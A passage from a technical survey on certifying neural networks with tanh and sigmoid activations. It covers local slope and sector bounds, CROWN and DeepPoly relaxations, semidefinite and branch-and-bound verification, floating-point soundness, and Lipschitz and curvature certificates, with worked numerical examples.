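The input interval determines only the centre of the sector at (3, σ(3)), and the constraint still holds for every input. If a pre-activation x is known to lie in [l, u], a verifier can also use constraints that fail outside that interval. These local bounds can follow the curve much more closely.

### Sector and slope limits for tanh

Take the interval [−r, r] first. The line from the origin to the graph's point at x has slope tanh(x)/x, which is the average of the derivative between 0 and x. The derivative falls on both sides of zero, so the average falls too and is smallest at the ends of the interval. The local sector is therefore

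[tanh(r)/r, 1].

A slope restriction compares any two points in the interval, and both of them can lie close to r. The slope between them then approaches the derivative at r, so the slope interval is

[1 − tanh²(r), 1].

| r | lower end of the sector | lower end of the slope interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0002 |

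At r = 2 the two lower ends are 0.482 and 0.071. The first is the slope of the line from the origin to (2, 0.964), which is higher because the line spans the steep part of the curve. The line between the points at 1.9 and 2 spans only the flat part and has a slope of 0.078.

A stability proof for an equilibrium at the origin can use the larger number, but a Lipschitz bound has to use the smaller one. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) covers both cases with one definition, in which the two points come from separate sets. The definition gives the local sector if one set is [−r, r] and the other contains only the origin, and the slope restriction if both sets are [−r, r].

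Even a small lower limit on the slope can tighten a Lipschitz bound. The two-neuron network that approximates the cosine had a bound of 1 under the global constraints. On its intended range, from −π/2 to π/2, neither pre-activation exceeds 2.571 in magnitude, so both slopes are at least 0.023. The changes a and b in the two outputs then both lie between 0.023d and d, and the bound falls to 0.977, compared with a true value of 0.93.

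### Intervals away from zero

The derivative of tanh is largest at the point of [l, u] closest to zero and smallest at the point furthest from it. This gives the slope limits for any interval:

- The lower limit is 1 − tanh²(x) at whichever end is further from zero.
- The upper limit is 1 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise 1 − tanh²(x) at the end closer to zero.

On [3, 5], the slope of tanh lies between 0.00018 and 0.0099. The global upper limit of 1 is about 100 times too large there, and so is a product-of-norms bound for a layer whose neurons all have inputs in this interval.

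Sectors through the origin have a similar rule. In Fazlyab and colleagues' version, an interval on one side of zero has the sector limits tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u. An interval that crosses zero has the smaller of these as its lower limit and 1 as its upper limit. (For negative intervals their formula gives the limits in the wrong order, but this is harmless because the product of the two factors stays the same.) *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) also treats positive, negative and zero-crossing intervals separately, and carries the resulting sectors through the weight matrices.

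For a saturated neuron, however, even the best sector through the origin fits poorly. On [3, 5] its limits are 0.200 and 0.332, so at x = 5 it allows outputs up to 1.66. The two lines bounding the sector diverge from the origin, so they are already far apart when they reach the interval.

Moving the centre onto the relevant part of the graph avoids this. For a centre c inside [l, u], *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses the smaller of the slopes from the centre to the graph's two end points as the lower limit. It uses 1 as the upper limit and notes that a tighter value exists. For c = 1.5 on the interval [0, 3], the lower limit is 0.060, and the steepest line from the centre goes to the point at x = 0 and has slope 0.603. Using that slope as the upper limit gives the sector [0.060, 0.603], compared with [0, 1] globally.

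### The same rules for the sigmoid

Since σ(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)tanh(x/2), the sigmoid's slope limits on [l, u] are a quarter of the tanh slope limits on [l/2, u/2]. Using σ′ = σ(1 − σ) directly is usually easier. The sigmoid's slope, like that of tanh, is largest at the point in the interval closest to zero. On [3, 5] it lies between 0.0066 and 0.0452.

The sector on [−r, r] has its centre at (0, 1/2). Its upper limit is 1/4 and its lower limit is

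(σ(r) − 1/2)/r = tanh(r/2)/(2r),

which is 0.190 at r = 2 and 0.121 at r = 4.

### Tangents and chords

A verifier can use one line above the curve and one below it, which need not meet, instead of a wedge with its tip on the curve. Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed this approach in CROWN, the forerunner of the verifier α,β-CROWN (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018), and Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed it in DeepPoly (*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, 2019).

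The choice of lines depends on whether the curve is concave or convex on the interval. For positive inputs, tanh and the sigmoid are concave, so the chord between the two end points lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. For negative inputs they are convex, so the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it. If the interval crosses zero, the curve has a convex part and a concave part, and neither the chord nor an arbitrary tangent is guaranteed to be a bound.

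| interval | line | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | upper | tangent at any point of [l, u] | tangent at u |
| | lower | chord | chord |
| u ≤ 0 | upper | chord | chord |
| | lower | tangent at any point of [l, u] | tangent at l |
| l < 0 < u | upper | through the left end point, touching the curve at some d ≥ 0 | through the right end point, with slope λ′ |
| | lower | through the right end point, touching the curve at some d ≤ 0 | through the left end point, with slope λ′ |

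For CROWN's upper line across zero, the touching point d solves

φ′(d) = (φ(d) − φ(l))/(d − l).

This equation has no closed-form solution for tanh or the sigmoid, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d lies beyond u, the chord stays above the curve, so CROWN uses it instead of the tangent. CROWN constructs the lower line in the same way.

DeepPoly needs no search. Its slope λ′ is the smaller of φ′(l) and φ′(u). Since φ′ increases for negative inputs and decreases for positive ones, it is at least λ′ throughout the interval. The line with slope λ′ through the curve's left end point therefore stays on or below the curve, which gives the lower bound. The line with the same slope through the right end point stays on or above the curve and gives the upper bound.

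For tanh on [−1, 2], CROWN's upper line touches the curve at d ≈ 0.458 with slope 0.816, and its lower line touches it at d ≈ −0.770 with slope 0.582. DeepPoly's lines both have slope 0.071. The area between CROWN's lines is 1.11, about a quarter of the 4.54 between DeepPoly's. But CROWN's upper line reaches 1.69 at x = 2, while DeepPoly's reaches 0.964, the true maximum. CROWN's steeper lines better reflect how the output changes with the input, but give looser limits on the output. A verifier can get tight limits without DeepPoly's lines, because tanh is increasing and its outputs therefore lie between tanh(l) and tanh(u).

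Both methods allow exactly one line above the activation and one below it. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) explains that with two constraints per neuron, a verifier can replace a general linear-programming solver with a specialised procedure. The procedure starts from the network's output, which is a linear expression in the last hidden layer's outputs. To get an upper bound, it replaces each of these outputs with its upper line where the coefficient is positive and its lower line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs, and the substitution repeats until only the network's inputs remain. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch-and-bound to feedback systems, describes this kind of linear relaxation as the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

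### Two lines as one quadratic constraint

Write L(x) for the lower line and U(x) for the upper one. Both y − L(x) and U(x) − y are nonnegative on the interval, so

(y − L(x))(U(x) − y) ≥ 0,

which a semidefinite programme can use like any other quadratic constraint. A sector is the special case in which the lines cross at a point of the graph.

For the sigmoid neuron with inputs from 3 to 5, the chord and the tangent at x = 4 are

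L(x) = 0.9526 + 0.0204(x − 3) and U(x) = 0.9820 + 0.0177(x − 4).

They are 0.012 apart at x = 3 and 0.006 apart at x = 5. With the linear inequalities y ≥ L(x) and y ≤ U(x), the output bounds take one line each:

y − L(3) = (y − L(x)) + 0.0102(x − 3)(5 − x) + 0.0102(x − 3)²,

U(5) − y = (U(x) − y) + 0.0088(x − 3)(5 − x) + 0.0088(5 − x)².

(The printed coefficients are rounded; the exact ones are half the slopes of the two lines.) The output therefore lies between 0.9526 and 0.9997, compared with 0.910 to 1 from the best global constraints in the previous section. The true upper limit is 0.9933.

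Using the product alone may give a weaker result than using the two lines, because the product constraint also holds where both factors are negative, beyond the point where the lines cross. The interval excludes those input-output pairs, but the S-procedure cannot simply discard them. How much weaker the result is depends on where the lines cross.

| tangent at | lines cross at | bounds from the product alone | bounds with the linear inequalities added |
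|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 3 | 0.9502 to 1.0429 | 0.9526 to 1.0429 |
| x = 4 | 7.4 | 0.9526 to 0.9997 | 0.9526 to 0.9997 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0.9526 to 0.9950 | 0.9526 to 0.9933 |

If the lines cross at an end of the interval and have slopes a and b, the loss in the bound at that end is h(a − b)²/(4(a + b)), where h is half the interval's width. For the tangent at 3, the loss is 0.0023. For the global sector, with slopes 0 and 0.172, the formula gives the loss of 0.043 found earlier.

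With the tangent at 4, dropping the linear inequalities leaves the bounds on y unchanged but loosens the bounds on some other linear combinations of x and y. For example, y − 0.0177x is at most 0.9113, but the product alone gives a limit that is 0.0002 higher. Such expressions matter in a network because a later neuron may combine y with other outputs that depend on the same x.

The linear inequalities cannot replace the product either, just as y ≥ 0 and 1 − y ≥ 0 could not replace the range constraint. Keeping the two linear inequalities, the product and (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 requires four multipliers per neuron, or 512 for the quadrotor controller with 128 neurons.

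The tangent point can be chosen freely. Placing it at the midpoint minimizes the area between the lines, while placing it at x = 5 gives the exact upper limit but leaves a gap of 0.027 at x = 3. More recent verifiers tune such parameters for the property being verified, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* extends this tuning to activations in general.

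### From the input set to the certificate

None of these constants are available until the verifier knows an interval for every neuron. It finds the intervals layer by layer:

1. **Bound the first layer.** Let input j lie within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ. A neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b then has pre-activations within |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … of the value w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b. For a box of inputs, this interval is exact.
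2. **Compute the local constants.** Each neuron receives its own slope limits, sector or pair of lines from the formulas above.
3. **Move to the next layer.** Because the activation is increasing, the outputs lie between φ(l) and φ(u). These output intervals form a new box, and steps 1 and 2 apply to the next layer.
4. **Solve the semidefinite programme.** The local constraints take the place of the global ones, and the solver looks for multipliers as before.

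*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* follows this scheme, except that it starts from a chosen interval for the first layer's pre-activations. In a feedback loop, the proof must also show that the state never leaves the region where the intervals hold. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* starts from an assumed box of states instead.

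For the input box in step 1, Fazlyab and colleagues tried adding products that combine the limits on two different inputs. With n inputs there are 2n² − n possible products, but they observed no improvement over using only the n products that involve a single input each.

Local constants must be recomputed whenever the input set changes, so a classifier needs new constants for every image. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025), which treats ReLU networks, omits local constraints because they need more assumptions about the inputs and the activation. Detailleur and colleagues propose an algebraic substitute for tanh that also avoids the propagation step, since its description holds for all inputs.

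### How loose intervals undo the gain

Step 3 forgets how the neurons in a layer depend on each other. A small network with one input u between −1 and 1 shows the effect. Its first layer has the two neurons of the cosine network,

y₁ = tanh(u + 1) and y₂ = tanh(u − 1),

and its second layer has a single neuron, tanh(z), with z = 3(y₁ − y₂).

The first layer's pre-activations lie in [0, 2] and [−2, 0], so y₁ lies in [0, 0.964] and y₂ in [−0.964, 0]. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of [0, 5.78] for z. Because this interval contains zero, the slope limit for the second layer is again its global value of 1.

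The true range of z is [2.89, 4.57]. It excludes z = 0 because y₁ and y₂ would both have to be zero, which requires u = −1 for the first neuron and u = 1 for the second. On this range, the slope of tanh is at most about 0.0122. Since y₁ − y₂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the Lipschitz bound for the whole network is 3 × 1 = 3 with the loose interval and 3 × 0.0122 ≈ 0.037 with the true one.

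CROWN's linear bounds recover the true range of z here. On [0, 2] the chord gives y₁ ≥ 0.482(u + 1), and on [−2, 0] it gives y₂ ≤ 0.482(u − 1). Subtracting cancels u and leaves y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.964, so z ≥ 2.89. The tangents at the midpoints, 1 and −1, also have equal slopes, so u cancels again and leaves y₁ − y₂ ≤ 2tanh(1) ≈ 1.523, which gives z ≤ 4.57. The u terms cancel exactly because this example is symmetric, but any method that keeps the outputs as functions of u benefits from their shared dependence on it.

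In deeper networks, interval arithmetic adds up absolute values at every layer, so errors tend to accumulate. Saturation stops them from growing without limit. A tanh neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, so the next pre-activation differs from its bias by at most the sum of the absolute weights. With 64 incoming weights of size 0.3, however, that sum is 19.2, and for a zero bias the constants on [−19.2, 19.2] are close to the global ones. The sector is [0.052, 1], and the lower slope limit is about 10⁻¹⁶.

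Tighter intervals take more computation. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as evaluating the network a few times. CROWN treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output and substitutes back to the input, which takes time proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes this kind of back-substitution as a lightweight way to tighten bounds, with linear programming as an alternative. A semidefinite verifier can use any of these methods, because it only needs the intervals to be valid.

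### Splitting intervals

If a verifier finds no certificate, it can split an interval in two and prove the property for each part. In the two-layer example, splitting the input range once, at u = 0, makes plain interval arithmetic useful. On each half, y₁ − y₂ lies between 0.762 and 1.726, so z lies between 2.28 and 5.18, and the slope limit drops from 1 to 0.041.

Singh and colleagues used input splitting to verify image classifiers under rotation, dividing the range of angles into equal parts and analyzing each one. This is practical for one angle, but halving each of the quadrotor controller's 17 inputs would give 2¹⁷ = 131,072 boxes, and halving each of an image's hundreds of pixels would give far more.

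The alternative is to split the pre-activation interval of a hidden neuron. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that once the verifier fixes the sign of a ReLU neuron's pre-activation, the neuron is linear and its relaxation error disappears. A tanh or sigmoid neuron stays curved after any number of splits, but the gap between the bounding lines shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's width. For the sigmoid on [3, 5], with tangents at the midpoints, the area between the lines is 0.0181. Splitting at x = 4 reduces the total area to 0.0047, by a factor of 3.8.

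In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), Shi, Jin and colleagues present GenBaB, which splits at the point that minimises the total area between the lines on both sides. This is not always the midpoint. For our neuron it is about x = 3.85, where the curve bends more, and splitting there removes a further 6% of the area. GenBaB computes good points in advance for a grid of possible intervals and stores them in a table, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model and 55 seconds for a tanh model. The verifier uses the same table for every input it checks with that model.

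Choosing which neuron to split is harder. Halving the intervals of all 128 neurons in the quadrotor controller would produce 2¹²⁸ cases, about 3 × 10³⁸, so branch-and-bound splits one neuron at a time. GenBaB keeps a pool of unproved cases. It repeatedly takes some out, splits each at one neuron and computes new bounds. It discards the parts it can prove and returns the rest to the pool, stopping when the pool is empty or time runs out.

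GenBaB ranks neurons by estimating how much splitting each one would improve the final bound. Computing the new bound in full for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB goes directly from the candidate neuron to the input, using linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs that the verifier stored during the first pass. Earlier ranking methods for ReLU dropped some of these linear terms, which made their estimates less precise.

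GenBaB also saves time by not recomputing the other neurons' intervals after a split. Recomputing them could give tighter bounds, because restricting one neuron usually restricts others, but each case would take longer. GenBaB adds the split to the calculation as an extra constraint with its own multiplier.

The method covers functions of several inputs, such as the products of gates and states in an LSTM. In an LSTM, one number may feed both a tanh and a multiplication, and splitting its interval tightens the lines for both. GenBaB chooses where to split such a number's interval by adding up the areas or volumes for all the functions the number feeds.

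Splitting also works with semidefinite programmes, since each part has tighter local constants. But each case requires its own programme, and solving one takes much longer than a pass of linear bounds. GenBaB can process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

### Safe rounding

The formulas assume exact values of tanh and exp, but a computer works with rounded numbers. A constant rounded the wrong way can exclude part of the curve, which makes the constraint false. Upper lines and upper slope limits must therefore be rounded up, and lower ones down. On [3, 5], the largest tanh slope is 0.009866…, so 0.0099 is a safe upper limit and 0.0098 is not.

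The two-line constraint tolerates rounding well. Lowering the chord by 0.0001 and raising the tangent by the same amount keeps the whole curve between them and loosens the bounds only slightly. A sector whose tip lies on the curve has no such margin at the tip.

Saturation creates a special problem for the formula 1 − tanh²(x). The difference between tanh(x) and 1 is about 2e⁻²ˣ, and beyond x ≈ 9 this is too small for single-precision numbers to represent next to 1. The computer rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1 and returns a slope of 0. In double precision the same thing happens beyond x ≈ 19. As an upper limit, a slope of 0 is wrong, because it implies that the neuron's output is constant. An equivalent formula for positive x avoids the subtraction:

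1 − tanh²(x) = 4e⁻²ˣ/(1 + e⁻²ˣ)².

The right-hand side increases with e⁻²ˣ, so an upper bound on the exponential gives an upper bound on the slope. The same argument bounds the sigmoid's slope, e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)².

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correctly rounded results for addition, multiplication and division, but only recommends them for exp and tanh. A verifier therefore has to widen the exp and tanh values from an ordinary mathematics library by that library's error bound, or use an interval library with proven error bounds.

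Singh and colleagues built such precautions into DeepPoly. It represents every coefficient as a small interval, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up, and computes the values and slopes of tanh and the sigmoid in the same way. For very short input intervals, rounding can still push an upper line below the curve before the line reaches u, which they report happens often when the perturbations are small. When DeepPoly detects this, it uses the box between φ(l) and φ(u) instead, which ignores the slope but is safe.

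They also point out that two earlier verifiers, Reluplex and Fast-Lin, were unsound under floating-point arithmetic. According to its project page, *ERAN*, the verifier that contains DeepPoly, is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the linear and mixed-integer solver that two of its analyses use.

Semidefinite solvers raise the same issue, because they return multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition only approximately. For example, a matrix that should have no positive eigenvalues may have one of 10⁻⁹. A common remedy is to require a small margin when solving, then check the final matrix with interval or exact rational arithmetic. Khalife and colleagues suggest checking the fitted constraints themselves, either with logical-formula solvers that account for rounding errors or with machine-checked proofs in a proof assistant such as Rocq.

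## Results for feedforward networks

These methods cover tanh and the sigmoid in theory, but researchers have mostly tested them on ReLU networks. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) and *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) use ReLU in every experiment. The main exception among the semidefinite methods is the work of Newton and Papachristodoulou, who also tested sigmoid and tanh networks.

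### Output bounds for sigmoid and tanh networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou bounded the outputs of a sigmoid network with two inputs, two outputs and ten layers of 50 neurons, and of a tanh network with twelve layers of five neurons. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution. Each neuron had two sector constraints, plus output limits from interval arithmetic. They compared the resulting bounds with those from interval arithmetic alone.

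They give the results as plots, not numbers. In both plots the semidefinite method bounds the outputs tightly, while interval arithmetic is very conservative.

The sigmoid network is an unusual test case because its outputs converge to a point, so it gives almost the same answer for every allowed input. Interval arithmetic does badly on such a network because its errors add up from layer to layer. A trained classifier has to give different answers to different inputs, so these plots are weak evidence of how tight the bounds would be for one. The researchers name real networks as a next step.

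They also measured how the method scales, stopping when a problem took more than 1,000 seconds. On sigmoid and tanh networks with two or eight neurons per layer, splitting the matrix into blocks let the method handle much deeper networks within that limit than it could without splitting. With eight neurons per layer, using multipliers of degree two removed much of that advantage.

### Output bounds for ReLU networks

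The most detailed figures for the semidefinite method come from DeepSDP, the implementation by Fazlyab and colleagues. For each depth, they generated 100 random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, and let every input vary by 0.2 around 1. The table gives the average upper bound on the output. The exact values come from mixed-integer programming, which was practical only for the two shallowest depths.

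| hidden layers | exact maximum | DeepSDP | earlier semidefinite method | linear programming | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's bound is 24% above the exact maximum, and the linear-programming bound is nearly four times the maximum. With five layers, the linear-programming bound is almost 14 times DeepSDP's, but it takes negligible time to compute.

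None of these numbers carry over to tanh or the sigmoid. DeepSDP's constraints describe ReLU exactly but can only approximate tanh. The growth with depth would also differ, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, whereas a tanh network's output can differ from its final bias by at most the sum of the absolute output weights, at any depth. A range constraint in the last hidden layer is enough to prove this bound.

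Fazlyab and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they dropped the coupled constraints between neurons in the same layer, but coupling neurons in different layers tightened the bounds. This finding may apply more generally. It is a drawback for the sparse methods, which rely on constraints that link only neighbouring layers.

Xue and colleagues used such sparsity to analyze ReLU networks that they had trained to predict the next state of a cart balancing a pole. They chained copies of a network together to predict several steps ahead. Each copy has four hidden layers of 40 neurons, so a three-step prediction has twelve hidden layers. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on this problem, even on a machine with 692 GB of memory. At 30 steps the matrix has 4,805 rows, but their first decomposition, Chordal-DeepSDP, needs no block larger than 121 rows.

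They prove that this decomposition loses no accuracy. The proof needs only sector constraints and constraints between neighbouring layers, so it covers tanh and the sigmoid, although the measured times are for ReLU. They allow only diagonal weights and cite the LipSDP counterexample, but that counterexample concerns differences between two runs and does not rule out coupling in a single-run safety proof. Wide layers remain a problem for this method too.

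Using a software tool to rewrite DeepSDP in its dual form often made it more than ten times faster, and faster than Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the larger tests. A second round of splitting restored Chordal-DeepSDP's advantage on deep networks.

Another test bounded the gain, the largest ratio of output norm to input norm, with every input between 0.5 and 1.5. Limits on each neuron's output gave bounds between 2.49 and 2.80 for one to five steps. Sector constraints alone gave no bound.

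### Global Lipschitz bounds

LipSDP, the semidefinite programme for Lipschitz bounds, uses only the weights and the activation's slope interval. Tanh and ReLU have the same slope interval, so networks with the same weights give the same programme and the same bound. Fazlyab and colleagues name only ReLU and leaky ReLU in their LipSDP experiments, but the running times should be a fair guide for tanh. The tightness of the bound does not carry over, because it depends on the activation and on the weights that training produces.

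For one hidden layer, LipSDP with one weight per neuron took 5 seconds at 500 neurons and 735 seconds at 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. Using a single weight for the whole layer reduced the time at 3,000 neurons to 473 seconds. The largest test had 500 layers of 100 neurons and took about 12 minutes with one weight per neuron and 4 minutes with one per layer. These times were possible only because the researchers split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds. The product is a valid bound, but it is usually looser than one computed for the whole network at once, because the pieces may not all reach their maximum stretch on the same input.

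On five-layer classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. Fazlyab and colleagues also say that the true Lipschitz constants are very close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound. A network's true constant can be below this norm, although no valid LipSDP bound can, because the slope interval [0, 1] allows every neuron to act as y = x. For example, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) equals u and has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. For a tanh network without biases, the norm is a true lower bound because every tanh has slope 1 when the input is zero.

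Later methods need less computation. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) splits LipSDP's matrix into smaller blocks and obtains identical bounds. *ECLipsE* uses the fact that each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. It eliminates the layers in order, much as Gaussian elimination removes variables, and passes on a single matrix that summarises the layers so far. The time then grows linearly with depth, but the bound can be looser because the algorithm fixes each layer's constraint weights before it reaches most of the later layers. A faster variant replaces the small semidefinite programme at each layer with a formula. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, however, LipSDP-based methods in general still scale much worse than multiplying the norms of the weight matrices.

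### Local Lipschitz bounds

Global bounds cannot benefit from saturation, but local ones can. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, certify quadratic constraints on the differences between any two inputs in a chosen region and between the corresponding outputs. A local Lipschitz bound L is the special case

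L²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0.

Other cases can say more. Take the two-neuron network that imitates the cosine, f(u) = tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1) − 1/2, for u between 0 and π/2. The first neuron's slope lies between 0.023 and 0.420 there, and the second's lies between 0.420 and 1. Subtracting gives a slope for f between −0.977 and 0, or

−Δf(Δf + 0.977Δu) ≥ 0.

This constraint proves that f never increases on the interval, which a Lipschitz bound of 0.977 would not.

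*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines local slopes with the layer-by-layer method. At each layer, the algorithm bounds how fast every pre-activation can change with the network's input. It multiplies this bound by the radius of the input region to get an interval around the pre-activation's value at the region's centre, then uses the interval to set new slope limits.

The method was tested on ReLU, leaky ReLU and ELU networks, but not on tanh or sigmoid networks. ELU levels off only for negative inputs and equals its input for positive ones. A small calculation with the two-layer tanh network from the previous section can partly make up for the missing tanh tests. That network computes tanh(z), where z = 3(tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1)) and u is between −1 and 1.

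1. The first-layer pre-activations lie in [0, 2] and [−2, 0], so both slopes are between 0.071 and 1.
2. The Lipschitz constant of z is therefore at most 3(1 − 0.071) ≈ 2.79.
3. At the centre, u = 0, z is 4.57. Since the radius is 1, z lies between 1.78 and 7.36.
4. On that interval the slope of tanh is at most 0.107, and the bound for the whole network is 2.79 × 0.107 ≈ 0.30.

For comparison, interval arithmetic gave a bound of 3, and the exact range of z gave 0.037.

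In the published experiments, a leaky ReLU network with 30 layers of 128 neurons had a product of norms of about 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient at the centre of the region had norm 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the true local Lipschitz constant. As the region shrank, the bounds from the two more accurate variants dropped sharply, one at a radius of 1/25 and the other at 1/125, and then came close to this lower bound. On ELU networks with 60 layers of 120 neurons and an input region of radius 1, the most accurate variant's bound was over 10⁹ times smaller than LipSDP's, partly because LipSDP had to work on ten-layer pieces.

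However, some of the slope limits that Xu and Sivaranjani print are wrong. For tanh on an interval [a, b], they give the upper limit as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). On [−1, 2] this is 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1, so a certificate based on this limit could be false. For ELU with negative inputs, they give the lower limit as a constant γ, but the slope is γeˣ, which falls towards zero. The ELU results are therefore trustworthy only if the code uses different limits. For the sigmoid, they use an upper limit of 1/4 on every interval, which is safe but looser than necessary on intervals where the sigmoid saturates.

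### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Verifiers based on linear bounds compute looser bounds than the semidefinite methods but need much less computation, so they can use the time saved to split the problem into smaller ones. Shi and colleagues applied their branch-and-bound method, GenBaB, to sigmoid and tanh networks, as well as to LSTMs and vision Transformers. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024. The ranking covers the whole verifier and many types of network, so it does not measure how much GenBaB helps with saturating activations.

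None of the semidefinite experiments described above includes α,β-CROWN, and no other result here compares the two approaches on the same sigmoid or tanh network, so the evidence is indirect. DeepSDP needed almost three minutes to compute one bound on a random five-layer network, whereas GenBaB handles architectures that would produce very large semidefinite programmes. For trained classifiers of realistic size, branch-and-bound looks like the better choice. Semidefinite methods have an advantage when the property is itself quadratic, such as a limit on the ratio between output and input norms, because such a property can be encoded directly.

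### Curvature bounds

A smooth activation also has a limit on how quickly its slope changes. For tanh, differentiating 1 − tanh²(x) gives

tanh″(x) = −2 tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)).

With t = tanh(x), its size is 2t(1 − t²) for positive x. The derivative of this expression with respect to t is 2 − 6t², which is zero at t = 1/√3. The largest value is therefore

(2/√3)(1 − 1/3) = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770,

and tanh reaches it at x ≈ ±0.658. Since σ(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)tanh(x/2), differentiating twice brings out a factor of 1/8:

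|σ″(x)| = (1/8)|tanh″(x/2)| ≤ 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096.

The sigmoid reaches this limit at x ≈ ±1.317. ReLU has no such limit because its slope jumps at zero.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, turn limits of this kind into robustness certificates. Let g(u) be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, so that a misclassification in favour of the rival requires g(u) ≤ 0. For any weight η ≥ 0 and any such u,

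½‖u − u₀‖² ≥ ½‖u − u₀‖² + ηg(u),

where u₀ is the original input. If m is the minimum of the right-hand side over all u, every misclassified input is at least √(2m) away. Finding a minimum is hard in general. But if the second derivative of g is at most K in size in every direction, the right-hand side is convex for every η up to 1/K, and an ordinary solver can find its minimum. The weight η does the same job as a multiplier in the S-procedure.

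For a network with one hidden layer, output weights vᵢ and incoming weight vectors wᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives is the sum of vᵢφ″(xᵢ)wᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons. In the cosine network both neurons have weights of size 1, so K = 2 × 0.770 = 1.54. Suppose the network classifies an input by the sign of f(u). The next table compares the distances that the two kinds of certificate guarantee with the true distance to a change of sign.

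| input | f(u) | from the Lipschitz bound of 1 | from the curvature bound | true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.023 | 1.023 | 1.153 | 1.533 |
| −1 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.531 | 0.533 |

The curvature certificate is better at both inputs because it uses the shape of f near the input, while the Lipschitz certificate assumes that f descends as steeply as possible throughout.

Larger weights can reverse this result. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its contribution to a slope bound but quadruples its contribution to K. Depth has a similar effect. If a neuron receives a pre-activation x(u) from earlier layers, its second derivative with respect to a single input u is

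φ″(x)(x′)² + φ′(x)x″,

so the slopes of all the earlier layers enter squared. Singla and Feizi note that ordinary training can produce large curvature bounds, especially in deep networks, and therefore small certificates. When they penalised the curvature bound during training, networks with two to four layers reached higher certified accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than networks trained with a method based on interval bounds. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compute the bound layer by layer, which makes it more scalable, and tested it on MNIST and the colour images of CIFAR-10.

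Curvature bounds can also be local. On [3, 5], the second derivative of tanh is at most 0.0196 in absolute value, about 39 times smaller than the global bound.

### Does saturation make a network robust?

If saturated neurons barely respond to their inputs, one might try to protect a network by saturating it on purpose. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried this. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, they added a penalty during training for each pre-activation, equal to its distance from the nearest point where the activation has slope zero. (The sigmoid has no such point, so in its case the penalty needs a substitute, such as the slope itself.)

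Nayebi and Ganguli tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the classification loss and moves every input by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. The saturated networks did better than networks trained on adversarial examples, and were also relatively robust to stronger, iterative attacks. They attribute this partly to very flat internal representations that still keep images of different classes far apart.

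Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found a different explanation. In highly saturated networks, the computed gradients were exactly zero or numerically unstable, so the attacks had no usable direction. Once they stabilised the gradient calculation, the attacks succeeded. They also noted that attacks that do not use gradients might still work.

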